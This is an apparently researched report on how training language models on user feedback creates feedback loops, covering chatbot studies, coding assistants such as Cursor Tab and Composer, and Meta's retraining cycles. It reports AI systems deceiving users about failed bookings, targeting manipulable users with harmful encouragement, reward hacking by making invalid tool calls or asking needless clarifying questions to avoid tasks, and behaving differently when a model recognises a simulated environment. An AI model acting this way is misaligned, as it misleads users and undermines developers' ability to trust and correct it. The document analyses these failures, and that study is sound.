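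They reasoned that if newer models had learned from more recent users, diversity should start to fall faster when the site switched to a new version. They tested this with a regression kink design, which compares the slope of a trend just before and after a date. Lineage diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test: the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 (p < 0.05 for each).

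Results for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo depended heavily on the measure. Only two of the six measures showed a significant fall. Topic entropy, which measures how evenly messages are spread over topics, rose (p = 0.06).

Over the whole year, value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. Heavy users' conversations tended to become less varied as they used the chatbot more, while light users' conversations became more varied. The paper suggests that new users were discovering more uses for the chatbot, or that light users who found it unhelpful had dropped out.

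A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether individuals had changed or different people had arrived. It adjusted for time, language and conversation length, among other factors. After each version change, a user's topic entropy was 0.106 lower (p = 0.035), and the average difference between the same user's conversations was 0.101 lower (p = 0.030). Both reductions are small, at about 14% of the standard deviation that the analysis left unexplained within users. Lineage diversity for value-related concepts fell by a similar 12%, but this could have been chance (p = 0.07). The other three estimates were also negative, with p-values between 0.35 and 0.98.

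The two significant results come from 227 users. Testing six measures makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, and neither result would remain significant under the strictest standard correction for this. But the measures overlap, so this correction may be too strict. All six estimates were negative, which is mild evidence of a real decline.

WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's. The conversations come from a mirror site that gave people access to OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues assume that its users behaved much like GPT users in general, so that WildChat could reflect a feedback loop running through OpenAI's other data. If the site attracted more programmers or testers, its trends might be weak evidence about the conversations OpenAI was collecting.

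The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap, from July to November 2023. The researchers therefore could not test the switch to the November 2023 version, and they had only a short recent record before the January 2024 switch. Any trend they fitted to that record is less certain than one based on a continuous year of data.

A regression kink design can rule out causes that change gradually, such as growing public familiarity with chatbots, but not other changes that happen on the same day as the switch. A new version may handle some tasks better, refuse others or attract people with particular tasks. Following the same individuals reduces the problem of new arrivals, but those individuals may still respond to new capabilities. Someone who found that the latest version wrote good code might ask about code more often and politics less. Her messages would become less diverse even if OpenAI hadn't trained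 that version on any user conversations.

A break at a version change is therefore evidence about how a model affects what people write, but only weak evidence that user data in its training caused the effect. People can also write about fewer topics without becoming more certain of their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments, including one with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some users. That experiment could establish whether the answers narrow what people write. To test the role of retraining, researchers would also need to compare versions of similar ability, only some of which had been trained on recent user data.

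## When training rewards a model for changing its users

In an example from the previous section, users came to prefer warm answers as a side effect of seeing so many. Training can also favour a behaviour because it changes users. Suppose a chatbot urges people to consult it before every decision. This irritates them at first and lowers its ratings, but those who follow the advice return more often and give higher ratings. If training rewards the chatbot for those later visits and ratings, it will strengthen the behaviour, even if nobody at the company wanted users to become dependent.

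The two cases would turn out differently if all the ratings came from people who had never used the product. Warm answers would still spread if newcomers liked them, but the advice to consult the chatbot would disappear because it would only irritate newcomers.

### How selection defeats a short-sighted objective

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. The change can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The researchers worry about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by learning more about readers or by making them easier to predict.

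Training a learner only on immediate reward looks like a simple safeguard, because changing users raises reward only later, so the learner should get no credit for it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
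| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns a learner half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner therefore averages −0.5 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Cooperation stands for changing the environment now to earn more later, so a short-sighted learner should defect. The researchers' basic short-sighted learners did defect when there was no outer selection process.

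The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate reward. But learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when they were compared, so the selection process copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. This happened even when learners were compared after every move, probably because a learner that cooperates on one move usually cooperated on the previous move too and is now receiving the benefit.

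The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the articles shown changed both readers' interests and their loyalty. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed its readers faster. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so tests on a less accurate system would have missed it. Krueger and colleagues built the articles' influence on readers into the simulation, so their result concerns how selection exploits that influence and doesn't measure how strong it is in real life.

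### Which version of the user should judge?

Once a model can change what people want, its developer has to choose which of their preferences to train on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a believer and want more. Bob scores the first showing at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and Bob's current preferences always count, H showings in a row are worth

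−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

One showing loses 100 points, two break even, and three gain 100, so a system that maximises reward over three or more steps will convert the user.

Rewarding the model according to Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the developer measures his preferences, the highest-reward policy is to keep him believing and win him back whenever he starts to doubt. Collecting new ratings may not help, because a Bob who still believes will ask for the same content again. Using his final preferences is worse, since converting him then increases the reward after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare using final preferences to ordinary RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

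We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. They would be the same if the recommender were promoting exercise that Bob dreads now and would later enjoy, and many people would then side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows only influence that every possible version of the person would prefer to the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system would have to do nothing.

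Later work has broadened the problem but has not removed the need to choose. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing AI's influence on how preferences form, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis from individuals to populations.

### Simulated users whose feedback can be gamed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a language model learns from users who reward harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

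Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who described a temptation such as drug use and approved of encouragement. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other users appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't call the gameable users gullible.

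This targeting is hard to detect with averages. If a model harms every gameable user and they make up 2% of traffic, the overall rate of harmful conversations rises by only two percentage points. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original.

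The researchers' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to talking users out of booking. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also found that when models were trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, better performance came with more misaligned behaviour.

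Most of these results show a model exploiting users' existing weaknesses rather than changing users to earn more reward later. The therapy conversations ended after one reply, so nothing the model did to a user could affect a later rating. The closest test of changing users was a task in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

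### Reward span and the choice of releases

If a company scores each reply separately, as Meta did in the single-turn training of its social chat model, an early reply gets no direct credit for making the user easier to please later. Scoring the whole conversation gives the reply that credit, even if the change in the user lasts only a few minutes.

Conversation length would be a particularly risky score. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. People who wanted romance may also have wanted longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that romantic messages prolonged the chats. But a reward model trained to predict length could still learn to favour romantic messages.

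In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, without waiting to see what happens. This removes the model's incentive to set up a later reward over several steps. The model can still learn useful long-term behaviour, but only the kind that the overseer understands and approves of in advance. The method can't stop a model from flattering someone in a single reply, and the multi-step incentive can return if the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes. In a deployment loop, this could happen if the approval draws on ratings from users whom the model has already influenced.

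Training over a longer time span can also discourage harmful influence. Clickbait raises clicks today but erodes readers' trust in a site, so training on a month of visits would penalise it, while training on the next click would not. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that chatbot ratings from a single session favour validation over long-term outcomes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no time span is safe in general, because a longer one also rewards slow kinds of influence.

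Developers sometimes choose a signal because it predicts users' later behavior, even though the training rewards only their immediate reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta AI chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more of these reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on this signal received 28% more Love reactions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because users often gave hearts to friendly farewells. The test measured reactions to different models, so it can't show whether the users themselves changed.

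Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted reactions to block releases that users would like less. Choosing among whole versions this way resembles population-based training. Choosing by user retention would extend the time span to weeks or months.

Suppose a company trains ten candidate models on single replies and releases the one with the highest user retention. The candidates vary by chance in how dependent they make their users, and this trait has a correlation of 0.2 with measured retention. The best of ten candidates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in retention, and therefore about 0.3 above it in the trait. If each new set of ten candidates varies around the previous winner in the same way, ten releases will increase the trait by about three standard deviations, even though training never rewarded a reply for creating dependence.

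Retention can also rise because the mix of users has changed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that one change to Pinterest's recommender improved average results on the home feed while engagement and retention worsened among users outside the core group.

A company could try context swapping by moving users between versions of its model every day, so that if one version created a habit, the other versions would benefit too. But they would also benefit if one version taught people something useful, and the company would lose a reason to choose that version.

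### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

The closest evidence from a production chatbot is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

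Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when it showed that a user had acted against her values or made a judgement that wasn't her own. The evidence for this was often the user saying that she regretted it. Users therefore seem to penalise influence that they notice and regret, but can rate a conversation highly when they don't notice the influence. The study doesn't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

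A reward model can weaken this signal. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit disempowering replies, then used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. Sharma and colleagues mention feedback loops as a possible cause, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

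### What a demonstration would need

None of these studies shows a production system learning to change its users because changed users give it more reward, and there are reasons to doubt that current systems do this. Many rewards cover only one reply, and developers combine them with safety and helpfulness scores. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two steps. Users also may not change in ways that increase reward. Kirk's participants, for example, tired of warm chatbots.

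The lack of a demonstration is still weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely publish the data that could provide one. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 and then published a disclosure about sycophancy, which *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites as a sign of the risks of training on user feedback. That case shows that feedback can change a model in unwanted ways, but it doesn't show that the model changed its users, since a model can learn to flatter people who already like flattery.

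A demonstration would first have to show that a model's behaviour changes users for long enough to affect later rewards. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative answers persisted a week later. Testing the model alone isn't enough. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a study with 10,101 participants found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. Laboratories replay old conversations with a new model, according to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), but this method can't show whether users have changed.

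A company could randomly assign people to two versions of a model for several weeks, then give everyone the same third version. Any difference in later ratings or visits would have to come from changes in the users, provided the company also counted those who had left. The effect might be small. If changed users accounted for a tenth of the 28% rise in Love reactions, detecting their contribution would take about 20 million prompts per group, while Meta's test had at least a million. This estimate assumes independent prompts and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

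The company would then need to show that training strengthens the behaviour because of this effect. It could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who had used that model for weeks and the other on ratings from people who had used a different version for just as long. If the behaviour grew only in the first copy, the model's effect on its users would be the likely cause.

To test whether a model can learn to change its users for reward, researchers could use a helpful behaviour, which would work as well as a harmful one and avoid the ethical problem. For example, a chatbot could ask people to include more detail in their requests, which might irritate them at first but improve their later results. If training on a month of ratings strengthened this habit and training on single replies did not, the experiment would show that a model can learn to change its users in this way.

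## Acceptance feedback in coding assistants

Programmers react to almost every suggestion a code editor shows them, whereas chatbot users rarely rate an answer. The editor shows a proposed continuation in grey as they type. They press Tab to accept it, or keep typing and it disappears. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. A company can measure it within seconds and train on it within hours.

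The log contains reactions only to the suggestions the product displayed. If training on acceptance also changes when the product displays suggestions, it changes which reactions the company can record next.

### Copilot's early filter

GitHub Copilot, an early and widely used code completion tool, used a filter to determine when to request a suggestion. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar (2022) reverse-engineered Copilot's editor extension and found that the filter was a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. An opening bracket before the cursor raised the score and a closing one lowered it, because code that ends in a closing bracket is more likely to be complete.

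If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request, so there was no suggestion for the user to see or for GitHub to examine later. Thakkar could read the formula's weights but could not tell how GitHub had chosen them. Engineers at Cursor, a rival, guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If GitHub had refitted such a formula using only users' later reactions, it would have had almost no examples from situations that scored below 15%.

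### A reward for staying silent

Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, to make this decision itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

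0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show suggestions only above that threshold. Rewards of 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would lower the threshold to 10%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, in which the model's choices vary at random and those that earn more reward become more likely. The method requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours when Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

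The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. On equal traffic, users would accept about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would show 790, and users would accept 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, and the total reward would rise from 50 to 106, almost entirely because the model would show fewer unwanted suggestions.

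GitHub's later figures follow a similar pattern. Its "next edit suggestions" feature proposes changes to existing code, and GitHub tested three new versions of the model in 2025 against the ones they replaced. The last column below is the product of the other two, treated as relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
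| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April version improved in both respects. GitHub made the May version offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained about getting too many. GitHub trained these models on recorded editing sessions and on scores from another language model, but used acceptance to help decide which candidates to release.

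The companies reported these figures about their own products, and neither published the underlying logs. The calculation also assumes that the number of requests stays the same when a model makes fewer suggestions. A trial at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, casts some doubt on this. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* that they set a filter to block about 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. They think users changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion.

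JetBrains tested a second filter, which hides suggestions after the model has generated them. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The declines were not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, but they occurred in all three languages.

### What the model can't learn from silence

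Acceptance data has survivorship bias because it covers only the suggestions that users saw. When the model shows nothing, the company doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. She may have needed no help, or the model may have failed to show a suggestion she wanted.

Random variation during training lets a withheld kind of suggestion return, but slowly. Let s be the chance that the model shows a suggestion in a certain kind of situation. The average reward there is s(p − 0.25). If a single adjustable number controls s through a logistic curve, the rate at which the reward changes with that number is

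s(1 − s)(p − 0.25)

At s = 1%, this is about 25 times smaller than at s = 50%. Suppose users once accepted only 10% of suggestions for a new programming library, so the model learned to stop making them. If users would accept 40% of a later version's suggestions, the model would take a long time to learn to make them again, and at s = 0 it never would. A real model uses the same weights in many situations, so learning from similar code could speed this up.

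The company could explore by occasionally showing suggestions that the model would withhold. Measuring an acceptance rate of about 10% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 suggestions, and users would reject about 3,100 of them. Doing this for 1,000 kinds of situation would take 3.5 million suggestions, which is less than 1% of Tab's daily requests. But a smaller company would need much longer to collect that many, and rare situations might not come up often enough.

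JetBrains engineers switched off their existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones. They report that this seriously harmed the user experience, which limited how much data they could collect for the filter that hides finished suggestions. For the same reason, they kept that filter on for both groups in the trial that blocked requests.

Manual requests are an easier way to learn when users want suggestions. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, trained a filter on data from Code4Me, a completion tool that people can also call with a keyboard shortcut. They treated every manual request as a moment when the user wanted a suggestion, even if the user then rejected it. But people who expect nothing useful from the tool won't request a suggestion, so manual requests are least informative where the tool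 has gone longest without offering one.

A company can also record what users write for themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes such a system at Tencent. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the user moves on, and treats whatever is then in the gap as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion. The company can then learn what would have been useful even when the user rejected a suggestion or never received one.

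Over five months of development, the acceptance rate among Tencent's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of code written by the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. In relative terms, those are increases of 39% and 9%. Unlike Cursor's figures, these suggest that the tool's contribution grew somewhat.

Echo's training data aren't independent of the deployed model, because the model had already written more than a third of the code. A mistake that a user accepts and leaves in place can become a training target for the next version. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a temporary workaround. They also found that the model became too reluctant to suggest code when it was trained on too many examples where the right answer was to write nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten others worked best.

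### How acceptance varies between users

Acceptance rates vary by programmer and language, so a single threshold affects users unequally. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, found higher acceptance of Copilot's suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that acceptance at Meta was 22% across nine languages and 19% for TypeScript.

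Among Tencent's external users, the acceptance rate before Echo was 26.8% for the six most common languages and 20.5% for the rest. At those rates, Tab's simplified reward would average 0.018 per suggestion in the first group and -0.045 in the second. Training on that reward would therefore tend to make the model withhold suggestions more often in the less common languages, leaving even fewer user reactions to learn from. With Echo, the acceptance rates rose to 39.7% and 32.0%, so the less common languages gained almost as much. Training on what users write may have helped, since programmers in those languages provide examples even when they reject the suggestions.

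Acceptance also varies with the kind of text suggested. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024) found that, among common kinds of suggestion, users accepted comments and text strings least often. A model trained only on acceptance could learn not to suggest these, including comments that explain the code to colleagues.

The evidence on how a programmer's experience affects acceptance is weaker. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which novices slowly accepted one suggestion after another, and sometimes followed unsuitable ones into long cycles of debugging. That research doesn't establish that novices accept more suggestions than experts do. If a novice accepts code that she can't assess, the training signal is the same as if an expert had checked the code and accepted it.

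According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer or project had a higher past acceptance rate. Growing trust could explain this, but so could easier work or a model that suits a particular project. The cause matters for training because trust can raise acceptance without any improvement in the code. Suppose a programmer accepts 20% of a certain kind of suggestion, then starts checking less carefully and accepts 30%. The average reward for showing one rises from −0.05 to 0.05, and the model learns to show more of them.

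Programmers also disagree about how often they want suggestions. In February 2026, Windsurf, another code editor, introduced a new completion model with an adjustable "aggression" setting. Windsurf claims 25% to 75% more accepted code. Such a setting spares people unwanted interruptions, but those who choose the most aggressive level will probably see the most suggestions and supply the most training records.

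Some companies have narrowed the group that supplies the feedback. GitHub offered large customers models trained on their own code and on their teams' reactions to suggestions, and Cursor is exploring something similar. Training on a smaller group's feedback fits the model more closely to that group, but also gives more weight to any bad habits its members share.

### Counting the code that remains

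Rewarding a high acceptance rate can favour suggestions that are too short to save much work. If users accept half of all 10-character suggestions and a fifth of all 100-character ones, each short suggestion shown adds an average of 5 characters and each long one adds 20. A model trained to maximise Tab's simplified reward would still favour the short suggestions and never show the long ones.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began also to optimise for "accepted and retained characters", which counts only the accepted text that stays in the code. A new model in 2025 raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, each accepted one added about 7% more retained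 text on average.

The early Copilot extension checked whether accepted suggestions remained in the code. Thakkar found that it ran these checks 15 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 10 minutes after acceptance. It counted a suggestion as still present if the changes to its words amounted to less than half its length. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) uses a similar rule and reports that 49.1% of suggestions passed it. According to the study, initial acceptance is misleading because users can delete or rewrite what they accept.

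Measuring how much of a completion users keep can also be misleading. GitHub's early reinforcement learning, which trained the model through rewards and penalties, favoured longer completions, and the model began adding too many comments. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing what the developer wanted. Counting retained characters would not reliably catch the problem, because a user may leave an unnecessary comment in place to avoid the effort of deleting it. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

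Ten minutes is also too short to reveal many bugs. Checking retention improves the judgement of suggestions that users see, but Copilot checked it only for accepted code, so the measure could not provide any information about suggestions that users never saw.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

After using this approach for Tab, Cursor applied it to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It tests the new version for serious regressions, then releases it behind "Auto", the setting that lets Cursor choose a model for the user.

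This training adds to a much larger process. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 by training an open model, Kimi K2.5, further on code and then using reinforcement learning in simulated copies of the Cursor environment. Live feedback can correct for differences between the simulation and real use.

In randomised tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor didn't publish the starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of replies were dissatisfied before, 9.7% would be now.

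The share of edits that persist has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and 80 persist. If it stops making the 20 riskiest, half of which would have persisted, the share rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the number of edits that persist falls from 80 to 70. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this produced the improvement, but one of the two failures Cursor reported worked in a similar way.

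Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Discarding an example leaves the weights unchanged, much as a reward of zero would. If a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, a real attempt at a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time averages −0.4, which is worse than the effective zero for an invalid request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. It hasn't said how it noticed the problem.

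Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a flaw in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but hasn't explained the change in detail.

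In both failures, Composer could avoid a likely penalty by not attempting the task. Tab's reward allows this by design, because a completion tool should often make no suggestion. But someone who has given an agent a task usually wants it done, so the agent's reward has to be lower for avoiding the task than for making a reasonable attempt.

The short cycle also limits which reactions can influence training. Cursor says that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By the time a user finds a bug a week later, Cursor could have released more than 30 newer versions. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will be judging a finished result.

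### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores its data. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack then becomes a "bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training.

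Neither of Cursor's cases supports this argument well. The broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but that could not lower the reward while Cursor was discarding those records. In the other case, the questions users received may have seemed reasonable, and Cursor found the problem by tracking the editing rate. Its account mentions no user complaints in either case. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both failures happened because it did not.

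Developers can also detect problems in simulated training. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* (2026), a later version of Composer found shortcuts in artificial tasks that required it to rebuild deleted features. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools, much as it had caught the fall in editing.

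Training with real users still has an advantage over simulation. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, told Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, that the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaves differently there than in production. Live use also shows how people respond to a clarifying question, which is hard to simulate. Cursor's cases suggest that real users can provide evidence of reward hacking, but that engineers may find it only by measuring something the reward does not include.

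The Qwen team at Alibaba goes further than Cursor and calls users the most faithful judges of a coding agent's work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team used a language model to label replies from senior engineers at the company across 125,528 sessions. Excluding opening requests, the model labelled 76.6% of exchanges neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually moved on to their next request without praise. The team also told the model to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so some replies labelled neutral may have expressed mild approval or annoyance.

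The team then tested ways to handle answers that users had disliked. Ordinary training on all answers gave an average score of 41.8% on three tests of software repair. Ignoring the disliked answers lowered the average to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A method that trained the model away from disliked answers did best, and raised the score on one of the three tests from 54.2% to 59.8%. Discarding failures can therefore remove examples the model would have learned from, besides creating the kind of loophole that Composer exploited.

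## Fifteen model versions retrained on social chat traffic at Meta

Meta's chatbot plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including characters that users design themselves. Each release took three to six weeks, whereas Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent within hours. Meta calls its retraining process CharacterFlywheel, and its March 2026 account of fifteen versions is a rare detailed record of a chatbot retrained repeatedly on its own traffic.

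Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the chatbot. It built the first seven versions between January and July 2024, before the public launch, and chose between them mainly with offline tests. The full deployment loop therefore ran only for versions 8 to 15, released between August 2024 and March 2025.

### One retraining cycle

Each cycle began with a sample of recent conversations. Meta filtered out unsafe content and identifying details, and capped the number of conversations per character so that a few popular ones could not dominate. It also used stratified sampling, which draws separately from each category of conversation so that rare categories don't disappear.

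Paid annotators then compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Some comparisons used a fixed conversation, while in others the annotators chatted with the model and chose between two replies at every turn. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote some of them.

Meta trained reward models on these choices. For each sampled prompt, it generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one if its score passed a threshold. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these replies along with safety data and other examples, then used a small set of preference pairs to fix urgent problems. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the chatbot's next reply in saved conversations.

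If the new version passed offline checks, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, which typically assigned about 10% of traffic at random to the new version and another 10% to the current one. The released version then produced the conversations for the next cycle.

The main reward therefore came from annotators, and users influenced training mostly by supplying conversations. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or press thumbs-up, but used their predictions only as extra scores when ranking replies for fine-tuning. Relying on annotators weakens one part of the loop, because users who have grown fond of flattery cannot reward it directly. But the annotators were judging replies to conversations that the deployed model had helped to write.

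### Results of eight releases

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used the chatbot that week. The table also gives the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

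| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

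Meta counts seven of the eight releases as improvements, including version 8, whose results on both measures could have been due to chance. Six versions had a statistically significant gain on at least one measure, and four of those had significant gains on both.

New features explain some of the gains. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Meta credits this with a 1.7% rise in breadth over a text-only model, which is version 9's entire gain. Version 10 could add pictures without being asked, and Meta calls this the main driver of that release's engagement.

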